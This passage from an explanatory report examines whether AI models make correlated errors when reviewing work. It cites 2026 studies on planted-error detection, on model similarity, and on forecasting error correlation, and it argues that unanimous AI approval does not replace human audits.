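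A different model can therefore still be a useful second reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also had incomplete records for the Claude reviews and excluded one doubtful run. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

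Teams should choose AI reviewers by testing them on cases with known answers and checking which errors each one misses, as well as how many. The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a first check that takes less work, which is to compare how much structure the two models' writing has in common. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs shared about half as many mistakes beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The link was modest, though, and even the least similar pairs shared some mistakes beyond chance.

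As with human reviewers, adding a different kind of evidence may help more than adding another model. People may also make different mistakes from the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three older models' errors in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Unanimous approval by AI reviewers should not exempt work from human audits. On Kohli's first set, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People who checked 50 of the 319 at random would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one mistake.
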